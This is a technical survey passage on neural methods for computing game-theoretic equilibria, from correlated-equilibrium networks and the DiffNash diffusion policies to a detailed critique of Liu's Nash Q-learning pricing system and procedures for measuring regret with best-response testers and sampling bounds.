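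Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2022), in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*, aimed to cover all games of a given size with a network that finds correlated and coarse correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. These equilibria rely on a shared random device. Their conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so any average of two such equilibria is another one. In the game with actions A and B, a device that tells both players to play A half the time and both to play B otherwise gives each an expected payoff of 0.55, and neither gains by disobeying. Nash equilibria also require the players to choose independently, and averaging two Nash equilibria can break that condition.

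The set of solutions is convex, so a rule such as "choose the equilibrium closest to uniform play" picks out exactly one, giving the network a single correct answer for each game. The network outputs a penalty for each possible deviation, and a formula computes the joint probabilities from these penalties. For coarse correlated equilibria with five players and 10 actions each, the network outputs 50 numbers instead of 100,000.

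The table shows the players' summed gains from ignoring the device, with payoffs scaled to a variance of 1.

| Size of game | Uniform play | Network trained on this size | Network trained on 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.10 | 0.027 | 4.44 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.89 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.59 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

A network trained on 8-by-8 games found equilibria of larger games, though not the ones the selection rule specified. On smaller games it did worse than uniform play. The network solved 4,096 games in 0.0025 seconds, while the conventional solver needed about 0.05 seconds for one.

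Outside two-player games with a constant total payoff, a correlated equilibrium usually does not yield a Nash equilibrium, so competitors who share no random device cannot use it. Another limitation, which Marris and colleagues call the main one, is that the approach takes the complete payoff table as input. For five players with 10 actions each, that table has 500,000 entries.

### Random actions from a continuous range

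When a game has only a few actions, a network can output a probability for each one. This is impossible for a continuous range of bids or prices, and a network trained by squared error to copy random actions outputs their average, which can be a very bad action. For example, in Colonel Blotto with three equally valuable battlefields, an equilibrium mix treats the battlefields alike, so its average is an equal split. An opponent who divides the whole budget evenly between two battlefields commits more to each than the equal split does, and wins both.

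Martin and Sandholm solved this by adding random numbers to the network's input. The network computes $a = f_\theta(o, z)$, where $o$ is what the player observes and $z$ is fresh noise. Training by pseudo-gradients adjusts the network so that it turns the noise into a distribution of actions. In a game with many steps, drawing new noise at every step randomises each action separately, whereas keeping the same noise for a whole episode amounts to drawing a policy at the start, as one does with a PSRO mixture.

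The number of noise inputs, or noise dimension, limits what such a network can represent. A smooth function of one number traces a curve, and a curve covers no area. The network could approximate a two-dimensional distribution by folding the curve back and forth very tightly, but Martin and Sandholm cite results showing that this takes a very large network. Theirs had only two hidden layers of 10 units. They trained each version for 100 million steps and repeated every experiment 20 times:

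| Game | Effect of the noise dimension |
|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto, 3 battlefields | 0 fails, 1 is slightly better, 2 or more works well |
| All-pay auction with known values | 0 performs poorly |
| Chopstick auction | 2 does about as well as more |
| Visibility game | 0 fails, 1 works, more converges faster |

In Blotto, an allocation has two free numbers because the third amount is whatever is left of the budget. In the chopstick auction, two bidders compete for three chopsticks in separate sealed-bid auctions. A pair is worth 1 dollar, a single chopstick is worth nothing, and a third adds nothing. In a known equilibrium, each bidder draws its three bids uniformly from the surface of a tetrahedron with corners $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$, $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0,0,0)$. Although a bid has three numbers, the surface is two-dimensional, and two noise inputs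 were enough for the networks to approximate it. The number of noise inputs needed therefore depends on the dimension of the equilibrium distribution, which is usually unknown in advance.

Extra noise inputs seem to do little harm. In the visibility game, each of two players picks a point between 0 and 1 and earns the distance to the other player's point if it is higher, or to 1 otherwise. Using more than one noise input sped up convergence, even though the action is a single number. A sensible default is therefore to start with more noise inputs than the action has dimensions.

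### DiffNash

Small networks of this kind may still miss parts of a complicated distribution, such as one with several separate clusters of good actions. Diffusion models, best known as image generators, handle such distributions well. They start from random noise and remove it in small steps, using a network trained to remove noise from examples. *DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion models as policies for two-player one-shot games with continuous actions.

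Ordinary training of a diffusion model needs examples from the target distribution. DiffNash has none, because its target is the result of an update called online mirror descent:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_i(a)\, \exp\!\big(u_i(a, \pi_{-i})/\eta\big),$$

where $\eta$ now controls the size of the update. The solution is to draw actions from the current policy and weight each one's training loss by the exponential term. If two actions are equally likely, earn 1 and 0, and $\eta = 1$, the first counts $e \approx 2.7$ times as much, and the new policy plays it 73% of the time. The weights need only payoffs, not gradients.

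Drawing an action takes 20 passes through the network, so DiffNash also reuses old actions. It corrects for changes in the policy since those actions were drawn by comparing how well the old and current networks remove the same noise, which takes one new pass per action.

Wang and colleagues compared DiffNash with three other methods. DeepFP (2019) uses fictitious play with randomised networks. DiffFP (2025) uses fictitious play with diffusion models and moves sampled actions up the slope of the payoff. Neural OMD makes the same update as DiffNash but draws actions from a normal distribution. In the forest game, guards try to catch attackers who steal trees, and payoffs are mostly numbers of trees. The "band" version of Blotto has payoffs designed so that the equilibrium is a narrow band of allocations. The table gives the sum of the two players' regrets, averaged over five runs.

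| Game | DeepFP | Neural OMD | DiffFP | DiffNash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1, 1 guard and 1 attacker | 246 | 217 | 493 | 80 |
| Forest 1, 3 of each | 373 | 315 | 741 | 122 |
| Forest 2, 1 of each | 330 | 314 | 358 | 264 |
| Forest 2, 3 of each | 687 | 500 | 822 | 301 |
| Forest 3, 5 of each | 566 | 761 | 801 | 528 |
| Forest 4, 5 of each | 777 | 1,141 | 823 | 623 |
| Blotto, 6 battlefields | 6.85 | 6.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
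| Blotto, 10 battlefields | 9.53 | 7.23 | 1.51 | 1.72 |
| Band Blotto, 6 battlefields | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| Band Blotto, 10 battlefields | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 0.53 |

The paper's main result is a reduction of 35.6% in the forest games and 24.7% in Blotto relative to the strongest baseline. These figures match a comparison of column totals, with DeepFP as the baseline in the forests and DiffFP in Blotto. Against the best alternative in each row, the average reduction is 34% in the forests but only 8% in Blotto, where DiffFP did slightly better in both ordinary versions. DiffFP fails in the forests because moving a guard slightly seldom changes who gets caught, so it usually has no payoff gradient to follow.

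The forest policies are still far from equilibrium. In forest 3, the best attack the evaluation found against the guards' policy earns 560 trees, while the attackers' policy earns about 30 against the best defence found. In an exact equilibrium, these two numbers would be equal.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the diffusion model. When Wang and colleagues switched off the reuse of a player's own past actions in forest 2 with three guards and three attackers, the summed regret rose from 301 to 797. That is worse than the 500 reached by Neural OMD, which has a much simpler policy and no reuse. Past actions make up only about 1% of each training batch, but they apparently keep the policy from collapsing onto a few locations.

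DiffNash also has a storage problem. It returns the average policy over all 2,000 rounds, so a player has to keep 2,000 networks, each with more than 130,000 weights, and draw one at random before acting. A natural last step would be to fit a single diffusion model to actions sampled from all of them.

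## A complete system: learning equilibrium prices for competing sellers

Liu combined search, storage and long-run valuation in a single training loop for a simulated market. The market is simple enough to check most of the method by hand, and several of the method's steps are wrong.

### The market

There are $N$ sellers of the same product, who set their prices at the same time. Customers judge these prices against a reference price $\bar p$, roughly what they expect to pay, which is the average price in the previous step plus random noise. The reference price is the state of the game. If $\tilde x$ is the current average price, expected total demand is

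$$f(\tilde x) = \beta_0 - \beta_2\,\bar p + (\beta_1 + \beta_2)\,\tilde x,$$

where $\beta_1$ is negative and $\beta_2$ is negative or zero. Demand therefore falls when prices rise, and at any given price it is lower if customers expected to pay less. The number of sales in each step is random, with this average. Customers then choose between the sellers by a softmax rule. For prices below $1/a$, seller $n$'s share and expected profit are

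$$\Phi_n = \frac{e^{-a x_n}}{\sum_i e^{-a x_i}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Pi_n] = \Phi_n\, x_n\, f(\tilde x).$$

Production is free and stock never runs out. Customers choose partly at random, so the cheapest seller doesn't win the whole market. This keeps the sellers from undercutting each other down to a price of zero.

Scenario 1, one of the parameter sets Liu tested, uses $\beta_0 = 15$, $\beta_1 = -1.05$, $\beta_2 = -3.1$ and $a = 0.1$. Suppose three sellers all charge 5 and the reference price is also 5. Demand is 9.75, and each seller earns 16.25. If one seller cuts its price to 4, its share rises only from 33.3% to 35.6%. Total demand rises to 11.13, but that seller's profit falls to 15.85. The cut also lowers the next reference price to about 4.67, which reduces demand in the next step.

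### Nash Q-learning

The training loop builds on Nash Q-learning, which Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, developed for Markov games with general payoffs. In ordinary Q-learning, a single decision maker moves its estimate of an action's value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With several players, there is usually no joint action that is best for everyone. Nash Q-learning therefore treats the estimated Q-values in the next state $s'$ as the payoff table of a one-shot game, called a stage game. It finds an equilibrium $\sigma$ of this game and uses each player's expected payoff there:

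$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \sigma(a')\,Q_i(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\sigma(a')$ is the probability of joint action $a'$ and $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. If the next state is a round of matching pennies, for example, the players mix equally and the sum is 1/2 for each of them.

Every update requires solving a game, and no efficient algorithm is known for general games. A game may also have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the update has to use one of them.

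Even with a perfect solver, the method is guaranteed to converge only under narrow conditions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Either every stage game during learning must have a joint action that gives all players their highest payoff, or every stage game must have a saddle point. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) defines a saddle point as an equilibrium where each player would earn more if another player deviated. The updates must also consistently use the joint action in the first case and the saddle point in the second.

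Price competition satisfies neither condition. Each seller in the two-seller pricing game earns the most when its rival charges as much as possible and it charges somewhat less, so the sellers' favourite outcomes differ. The equilibrium at (4, 4) isn't a saddle point, because a rival that cuts its price to 3 lowers the other seller's profit from 32 to 28.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that the conditions must hold for all the intermediate Q-values, which is very unlikely and hard to check in advance. They also point out that when there are several equilibria, players need some outside means of agreeing on one, which leaves little reason to use learning for coordination.

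Hu and Wellman tested learning on two grid games whose stage games violated their theorem's conditions. Learning still always converged in the first game, which had a single set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed in the second, which had three. A fixed rule for selecting an equilibrium can help. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ranks equilibria by the players' total expected Q-value in its experiments. Its convergence theorem requires that small errors in the payoffs cause only small errors in the selected values. This condition can fail when two equilibria have nearly equal totals but divide them differently among the players.

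### Three networks in place of an equilibrium solver

Liu replaced the solver with black-box search and stored the results in neural networks:

| Network | Input | Output | What it learns to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | State and all sellers' prices | Long-run value for each seller | Reward plus discounted equilibrium value of the next state |
| $\Gamma$ | Policy profile | Largest gain from deviating, in each state | Gains found by a search |
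| $\Psi$ | State | Price probabilities for every seller | The policies for which $\Gamma$ predicts the smallest gain |

All sellers are identical, so they can share one $Q$ network. $\Gamma$ is a surrogate for the inner search of nested regret minimisation. Once trained, it can estimate the gain for a new profile without another search. $\Psi$ stores the policies and supplies the equilibrium probabilities for the Q-learning update.

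To measure a gain, the method first needs the value of a policy profile. Liu defines it as the largest product of a Q-value and the probability of the corresponding joint action:

$$V_n(s,\pi) = \max_{x}\; Q_n(s,x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(x_i \mid s).$$

The gain $\delta$ is the most that seller $n$ can add to this value by changing its own probabilities in state $s$. The update of $Q$ uses the same product in place of the expected equilibrium payoff.

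Both searches use TuRBO, the trust-region form of Bayesian optimisation. TuRBO normally varies each number independently, so its candidates are not valid probabilities. The modified version, TuRBO-p, divides each seller's numbers by their total so that they sum to one.

### The algorithm step by step

Training starts with an initial profile $\pi$, random weights in all three networks and a simulated market. Each episode begins at a random reference price and repeats the following steps:

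1. $\Psi$ takes the current state and returns price probabilities for every seller.
2. Each seller draws a price from its probabilities.
3. TuRBO-p searches for the most profitable deviation from the current profile $\pi$, using $Q$ to value the candidates, and records the gain.
4. TuRBO-p searches for the profile $\pi^*$ with the smallest gain according to $\Gamma$.
5. The market applies the prices drawn in step 2 and returns the sellers' rewards and the next reference price.
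6. The program saves the state, prices, rewards, gain, profile $\pi$ and next state in a replay memory, a store of past experience for training.
7. Once the memory holds more than one batch, the program draws a random batch and computes the target for $Q$. It then adjusts all three networks to reduce their squared errors.
8. $\pi^*$ becomes the current profile $\pi$, and the next step begins.

The last step is useful because step 3 of the next round then measures the actual gain for the profile that $\Gamma$ has just recommended, and the result becomes training data. If $\Gamma$ wrongly predicted a small gain, the new data may correct it, provided that the search in step 3 finds the profitable deviation.

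The published listing leaves some details unspecified. The memory stores $\pi$ but not $\pi^*$, although $\Psi$ needs a target $\pi^*$ for every state in the batch. Recorded gains also go out of date, because the search computed them with an earlier version of $Q$.

### Settings and results

Each seller chose from ten prices, and the reference price had ten levels. Training lasted 40 episodes of at most 30 steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most ten TuRBO-p evaluations per search. $Q$ had three hidden layers of 75 units, and $\Gamma$ and $\Psi$ each had three hidden layers of 1,500 units.

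Liu tested markets with three and five sellers. The plots show the average reward over all sellers, the reward of one randomly chosen seller, and a shaded band of theoretical equilibrium rewards. The average and individual rewards mostly end up inside the band. The errors of $Q$ and $\Psi$ on their training targets also fall.

This training run is very short, with at most 1,200 steps, while a market with three sellers has 10,000 combinations of state and joint prices, and one with five has a million. If the listed $\alpha$ of 0.001 is the one in the Q-learning update, as the notation suggests, 100 updates of the same entry would move it less than 10% of the way to its target. A falling training error is weak evidence of learning here, because the targets for $Q$ depend on $Q$ itself, and $\Psi$ can fit its targets accurately even if they are far from equilibrium.

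The experiment also doesn't test whether networks can replace a table too large to store. For three sellers, a complete policy table has 300 entries, while $\Psi$ has about 4.5 million weights.

### The value of a mixed policy

A policy's value should be its expected payoff, which is a sum over all joint actions. Liu's formula keeps only the largest term.

In matching pennies, if both players mix equally, each of the four joint actions has probability 1/4. Player 1 earns 1 when the coins match, so the formula gives its policy a value of $1 \times \tfrac14 = 0.25$. If player 1 switches to always showing heads, the probability that both show heads rises to 1/2 and the formula gives 0.5, so the method computes a gain of 0.25. But player 1's expected payoff is 1/2 before and after the switch, and its true regret is zero.

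Equal mixing still has a smaller reported gain than any other profile in this game, so an exhaustive search would find the right answer. But this changes if every payoff is 10 higher, which has no effect on the players' incentives:

| Profile | Largest gain by the product formula | True largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both mix equally | $11 \times \tfrac12 - 11 \times \tfrac14 = 2.75$ | 0 |
| Both always show heads | $11 - 10 = 1$ | 1 |

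A search that minimises the reported gain now prefers the profile in which player 2 always loses to the exact equilibrium.

The formula penalises randomness, because spreading probability over more actions makes each product of probabilities smaller. This also distorts learning. If three sellers choose among ten prices with equal probability, each joint action has a probability of 1/1,000. A next state with a true value of 160 then counts as only 0.16 in the update of $Q$, so the sellers almost ignore the future. With five sellers, the factor is 1/100,000.

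When every seller always charges a single price and values are positive, the product has only one nonzero term and equals the expected value. The error therefore does less harm in Liu's market, which has equilibria without random pricing, than it would in a game that requires mixed strategies. It still affects training whenever $\Psi$ assigns substantial probability to several prices.

### Ten evaluations for thirty probabilities

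With three sellers and ten prices, the search for a low-gain profile has to set 30 probabilities, of which 27 can vary freely because each seller's must add up to 1. The ten evaluations in Liu's system are far too few. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TuRBO, used 500 evaluations for its smallest problems, with six or ten variables, and 20,000 for a problem with 60. It usually used 20 to 200 evaluations for the starting points alone. The search in Liu's system ends before TuRBO could shrink its trust region even once, so it is little better than random guessing.

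The search for a deviation is easier, since it varies only one seller's ten probabilities. But dividing random numbers by their total makes good candidates extremely rare. Some single price is always a best deviation, so the search should try policies that put nearly all their probability on one price. If the ten numbers are uniformly random between 0 and 1, the largest probability is typically a little under 20%. The chance that any price gets 90% or more is

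$$\frac{1}{9^9 \cdot 9!} \approx 7 \times 10^{-15}.$$

This search therefore understates gains, and $\Gamma$ learns the understated values.

The program could find the best deviation under $Q$ exactly, without an optimiser, by trying each of the ten prices. Each of these ten evaluations would average the Q-values over the rivals' 100 joint actions, or 10,000 with five sellers.

The search for $\pi^*$ doesn't need to be black-box either. $\Gamma$ is a neural network, so backpropagation can compute its gradient with respect to its inputs as easily as with respect to its weights, although Liu justifies black-box search by the difficulty of evaluating this gradient. Eriksson and colleagues themselves mention that automatic differentiation often makes gradients available in machine learning. Even without gradients, evaluating $\Gamma$ takes so little time that the search need not stop after ten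 attempts.

### Where the theoretical band comes from

The band of equilibrium rewards is the main evidence for the method, but its derivation doesn't match the market's profit formula. Demand in that formula depends on the average price, whereas Liu's appendix uses the deviating seller's own price. With three sellers, raising one price by 1 raises the average by only a third, so the appendix triples the effect of a price change on demand.

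To see how much this changes the equilibrium, suppose that all three sellers in Scenario 1 charge $x$ and the reference price is also $x$. Demand is then $15 - 1.05x$. A seller that raises its price slightly increases its revenue per sale at a relative rate of $1/x$ and loses market share at a relative rate of $a(1 - \tfrac13) = 0.0667$. With the reference price fixed, demand falls by $1.05 + 3.1 = 4.15$ for each unit by which the relevant price rises. At an equilibrium, the gain must balance the losses. For the market's own formula, this gives

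$$\frac1x = 0.0667 + \frac{4.15}{3\,(15 - 1.05x)}, \qquad x \approx 4.85,$$

and for the appendix's version,

$$\frac1x = 0.0667 + \frac{4.15}{15 - 1.05x}, \qquad x \approx 2.49.$$

A further error changes the result again. To find the most profitable price cut $d$, Liu bounds the growth in the seller's share by $e^{kd}$, where $k$ is a constant, but then rewrites this as $e^k e^d$. For $k = 0.1$ and $d = 2$, the first expression is 1.22 and the second is 8.17. The mistake makes a small price cut appear to increase the seller's share at a rate of 100% per unit instead of 6.7%. With this rate, if all three sellers charge $x$, the best cut is zero when $1/x = 1 + 4.15/(15 - 1.05x)$, which gives a price of about 0.77.

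The table shows what would happen in the market itself at each of these prices. The last column gives the most one seller could gain in a single step when the reference price equals the common price.

| Calculation | Common price | Profit of each seller | True one-step regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market's own formula | 4.85 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Demand follows the deviator's price | 2.49 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
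| Same, with the wrong exponential | 0.77 | 3.7 | 6.8 |

The final formula for the best price cut also doesn't solve the equation printed just before it. At common prices of 2.49 and 4.85, it involves the square root of a negative number. To convert equilibrium prices into rewards, Liu multiplies price by demand but leaves out the seller's market share. At 4.85, this gives 48.1, the income of all three sellers together, although the plotted rewards are for one seller. The code behind the plots may differ from the printed formulas, but the derivation as published doesn't support the band.

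A band that is correct for continuous prices would also be a poor test for sellers limited to ten prices. Liu counts a price as an equilibrium if the gain from deviating is below 0.0001. Suppose the ten permitted prices are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and all three sellers charge 5 at a reference price of 5. No seller can gain in that step by switching to another permitted price, but a seller free to choose any price could gain about 0.0095. That is nearly 100 times the tolerance, or about ten times the tolerance if it applies to each sale.

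### From one step to the whole game

All of these equilibrium prices are for a single step. In the Markov game, sellers also have to consider how today's prices affect tomorrow's reference price. Liu tries to connect the two problems with a proof that an approximate equilibrium of the one-step game is also an approximate equilibrium of the Markov game, with a different bound $\delta$. The proof sets $\delta$ using the difference between the highest reward in any state and the average reward. This shows only that some bound exists, which is true of every policy profile in a game with bounded rewards and discounting. It doesn't show that $\delta$ is small when the one-step $\epsilon$ is small.

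Scenario 1 shows how large the difference can be. Suppose all three sellers charge 4.85 in every state and the reference price starts at 4.85. No seller can gain anything in a single step. But suppose one seller permanently raises its price to 7.9 while the others stay at 4.85:

| | Stay at 4.85 | Switch to 7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the first step | 16.0 | 12.1 |
| Profit in each later step | 16.0 | 18.8 |
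| Discounted total, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 160.2 | 181.4 |

In the first step, customers compare the new prices with the old reference price and buy less. The reference price then rises, demand recovers, and the seller earns more than before in every later step. The profile's one-step regret is zero, but its regret in the Markov game is at least 21, or 13% of the seller's total profit.

If the sellers look ahead, the equilibrium price itself is different. Suppose that each seller charges a constant price. A seller that raises its price by a small amount in one step raises the next reference price by a third of that amount. The discounted effect on demand offsets $0.9 \times 3.1 = 2.79$ of the 4.15 in the first equation, so the condition becomes

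$$\frac1x = 0.0667 + \frac{1.36}{3\,(15 - 1.05x)}, \qquad x \approx 7.6.$$

Each seller then earns about 17.8 per step. A short-sighted seller could gain 3.1 in one step by cutting its price to about 5.2, but would lose more later, when customers expect lower prices. The one-step test therefore accepts a profile with high long-run regret and rejects an equilibrium of the long-run game. This also contradicts Liu's claim that minimising $\delta$ minimises the one-step gain.

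A useful link between single steps and the whole game does exist. Let $Q_i^\pi$ be the true Q-function of the profile $\pi$, which includes the future effects of each action. If no player in any state can raise its expected $Q_i^\pi$ by more than $\epsilon$ by changing its current action, then its regret in the whole game is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

or $10\epsilon$ with $\gamma = 0.9$. The reason is that a long deviation consists of many single-step deviations, and discounting limits their total. The bound requires accurate Q-values for the profile in question and expected values instead of the largest product.

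### Rewards inside the band

Even a correct band would show only that sellers earn about as much as they would in equilibrium. In Scenario 1, if all three sellers charge 4.85 and customers expect that price, each earns 16.0, and the one-step regret is 0 because no seller can earn more in the next step by changing its price alone. If all three charge 9.44 and customers expect that, each also earns 16.0, because the higher price compensates for lower demand. But a seller could then cut its price to 5.4 and earn 24.7 in the next step, so the one-step regret is 8.7.

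Profits can rise as a profile moves away from equilibrium, as they do at (6, 6) in the two-seller game, so higher rewards wouldn't be better evidence. In Scenario 1, a constant common price of 7.14 maximises the sellers' long-run profits and earns each of them 17.9. Sellers would earn more under a method that settled on this price than under one that reached either the one-step equilibrium or the equilibrium among constant prices.

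Strong performance against particular opponents is not evidence of low regret either. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a system called DORA to play a two-player version of Diplomacy, a board game in which players move simultaneously. DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%, after a correction for luck. But another program, which they trained specifically to beat it, won 90.5% of its games against DORA.

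### What is worth keeping

DORA resembles Liu's system and shows that the general design can work at a much larger scale. It builds on Nash Q-learning and trains one network to predict the value of each state and another to propose actions. In every state it visits, it approximates an equilibrium of the stage game restricted to a small set of candidate actions. The value network learns the expected payoff in this equilibrium, and the policy network learns the equilibrium's action probabilities.

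The main difference is that DORA has a proper solver for its small stage games, regret matching, which repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more in earlier rounds. DORA also changes a few orders in its current candidate actions to find good ones that the policy network missed. This was effective because good moves in Diplomacy often resemble each other. Sampling possible moves uniformly at random helped much less.

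The learning rule that DORA approximates has been proven to converge only in two-player zero-sum games and some other special cases. In seven-player Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues found that separate training runs seemed to reach incompatible equilibria. One agent playing against six from the other run scored 3% or 7.5%, depending on which run it came from, while an equally good player would average 14.3%. A pricing system could have the same problem if its sellers' policies came from separate training runs.

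A repaired version of Liu's method could keep the loop of playing, measuring gains and storing improved policies, but it would need several changes:

- **Values:** use expected payoffs both to measure gains and to update $Q$.
- **Deviations:** try each of the ten prices instead of searching over random probabilities.
- **Equilibrium search:** use a game solver or a gradient method, with enough steps to make progress. If there are several equilibria, apply the same selection rule throughout, so that $\Psi$ doesn't learn an average of incompatible policies.
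- **Training:** run many more episodes, and recompute stored gains as $Q$ improves.

These changes would leave little use for $\Gamma$ in this market. $\Gamma$ is supposed to avoid slow searches for deviations, but once $Q$ is available, trying all ten prices takes almost no time. $\Gamma$ might still be useful with continuous prices or many more actions, where the exact gain is harder to compute.

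The evaluation needs the most work, but the market is small enough to make this easy. After training, dynamic programming can compute each seller's best response to the rivals' fixed policies, using the known market equations to find the value of every state. With only ten states and ten prices, this would take a fraction of a second per seller. It would give the seller's regret in the whole game without relying on a theoretical band or on the learned $Q$, whose errors could hide a profitable deviation.

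In larger markets, a test can start with a case whose long-run equilibrium is known. *Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025) does this with Reinhard Selten's 1965 pricing model. A firm with demand level $D$, unit cost $c$ and price $p$ sells $D - p$ units and earns $(p-c)(D-p)$. Its demand level then rises if its price is below average and falls if its price is above average, so a price cut now attracts customers for later rounds.

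Selten derived an equilibrium for the complete game, which lasts a fixed number of rounds and in which every firm observes all the demand levels. In this equilibrium, each firm's price is a linear function of its own demand level, with coefficients that depend on the firm and the round. Unlike Liu's band, this solution accounts for the effect of the current price on later profits.

Pieroth and colleagues then let firms leave the market if their demand falls too low, which makes the equilibrium too hard to derive. They trained the firms' policies with deep reinforcement learning and used a separate procedure to compute an upper bound on how much any firm could gain by deviating. By this test, learning reliably reached approximate equilibria. When firms had different costs, some of these equilibria involved predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its price to drive out a competitor and raises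 it afterwards.

No later paper appears to have reused Liu's complete method or corrected its errors.

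## Measuring how far a learned policy is from equilibrium

The rewards in Liu's market could not be used to tell whether any seller would gain by changing its prices. A direct test is to keep the other players' policies fixed and train a new policy for one player solely to earn more than the policy it replaces. If the new policy does earn more, the original policies are not an exact equilibrium, and the gain is a lower bound on how far they are from one.

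### The test procedure

1. Freeze the whole profile in the form the players will actually use. If networks store the policies, test the networks, not the search results they were meant to copy.
2. Choose a player and train a replacement policy, the tester, against the frozen policies of the others. Use a different method from the one that produced the profile, and a larger budget than its search for deviations had.
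3. Repeat the training with several random seeds. Start some testers from random weights and at least one from the player's current policy.
4. Freeze the testers. Measure the payoffs of each tester and of the current policy in fresh simulator runs.
5. Do the same for every other player. Interchangeable players who share a policy need only one test.
6. Report the largest gain for each player with its margin of error, the range of payoffs, and the method and budget behind the testers.

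Step 2 uses a different method because a test that repeats the search's method can miss the same deviations. In the pricing game, trying only prices of 1.5 and 2.5 reveals no gain from deviating from the collusive price of 6, but trying every multiple of 0.5 reveals a gain of 4.5.

The tester may also need memory to find the most profitable deviation if part of the state is hidden or the other players react to earlier moves. It needs no memory if it observes the current state and the frozen policies depend only on that state, because some best response then does too.

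### Why the result is a lower bound

Regret is the gain from the best of all alternative policies, and the tester is only one of them. If $\tau_i$ is the tester for player $i$, then

$$\rho_i(\pi) \;\ge\; U_i(\tau_i, \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi),$$

with equality only if $\tau_i$ is an exact best response. A gain of 0.2 therefore proves a regret of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. A gain of zero can mean that the profile is an equilibrium or that the tester is weak. The regret of 11.14 that Kalanther and colleagues measured for NePPO is also a lower bound, because they found the deviations by reinforcement learning.

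One way to judge a tester is to try it on policies whose regret is known. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) did this in *Approximate Exploitability* for a general-purpose tester called ISMCTS-BR. Before each move, ISMCTS-BR uses the opponent's policy and moves so far to calculate the probability of each hand the opponent might hold. It then samples hands, simulates how play might continue, and uses a neural network to estimate the value of positions it doesn't play to the end. The network is trained on the results of these searches.

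ISMCTS-BR earned 90% to 100% of what an exact best response would earn against opponents that moved at random. It earned 95% to 99.9% against approximate equilibrium policies in seven small games. The percentages become less informative near equilibrium, where a tiny absolute error is a large share of the possible gain.

Results against Slumbot, a strong poker program, were less reassuring. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand against a reproduction of the 2016 program. Local best response, an older and much simpler tester, won 522 or 763 against the original, depending on which bets it could make. When it was not allowed to bet or fold in the first two rounds, it won 3,763 or 4,020, compared with the 750 a player would lose by folding every hand.

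The most profitable tester was thus a simple one with fewer options, because the restriction kept it out of situations that its rule of thumb misjudged. Extra options never lower the gain of an exact best response, but they can lower the gain of an imperfect one. Since every tester gives a lower bound, it makes sense to run several kinds and keep the highest result.

Timbers and colleagues also tested two Go programs trained by the AlphaZero method, in which a program learns by playing against itself. The first won only 23% of its games against the second but was harder to exploit. The tester won about 20% of games against the first program and 40% against the second. They then changed the tester's training so that it first faced a program that simulated only one continuation per move, then 10, and so on up to 800. The tester's win rate rose to around 90%. The Go programs had not changed,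 so the earlier figures had mostly reflected the tester's difficulty in learning.

### How many runs does a measurement need?

Even with a perfect tester, the measured gain is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of runs. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of $m$ independent runs differs from the true average by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this probability to 5% gives

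$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}.$$

With 1,000 runs, $t$ is about 0.043. A gain is the difference between two averages, so with 1,000 runs per average, its margin is about 0.061. An exact equilibrium could therefore appear to have a regret of 0.05. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 37,000 runs for each policy. In a Markov game, a run is a whole episode, because rewards within an episode depend on one another.

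Reporting the largest of several noisy gains adds an upward bias. To correct for this, the permitted 5% chance of error can be divided among the testers. Three players with five testers each produce 15 gains. If each comparison uses 10,000 runs per policy, subtracting 0.024 from the largest measured gain gives a lower bound on the largest regret with 95% confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs, so its margin of error is wider than necessary when most runs give similar results. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) derives a bound that also uses the measured variance. For 1,000 runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, this bound gives a margin below 0.02, compared with 0.043 from Hoeffding's inequality.

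They also show that if every estimated payoff in a simulated game is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, an exact equilibrium of the estimated game has a true regret of at most $2\epsilon$. The same bound applies to the payoff tables of PSRO. Conversely, every true equilibrium has an estimated regret of at most $2\epsilon$, so a search of the estimated game misses none of them if it keeps every profile with an estimated regret of up to $2\epsilon$. The profiles it keeps have a true regret of at most $4\epsilon$.

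The guarantee requires many runs because all the payoffs must be accurate at once. Three sellers with ten prices each have 1,000 joint actions and 3,000 payoffs. With 1,000 runs per joint action, or a million in total, Hoeffding's inequality gives $\epsilon \approx 0.076$, so an exact equilibrium of the estimated game could have a true regret of up to 0.15. Reducing that bound to 0.01 would take about 234 million runs.

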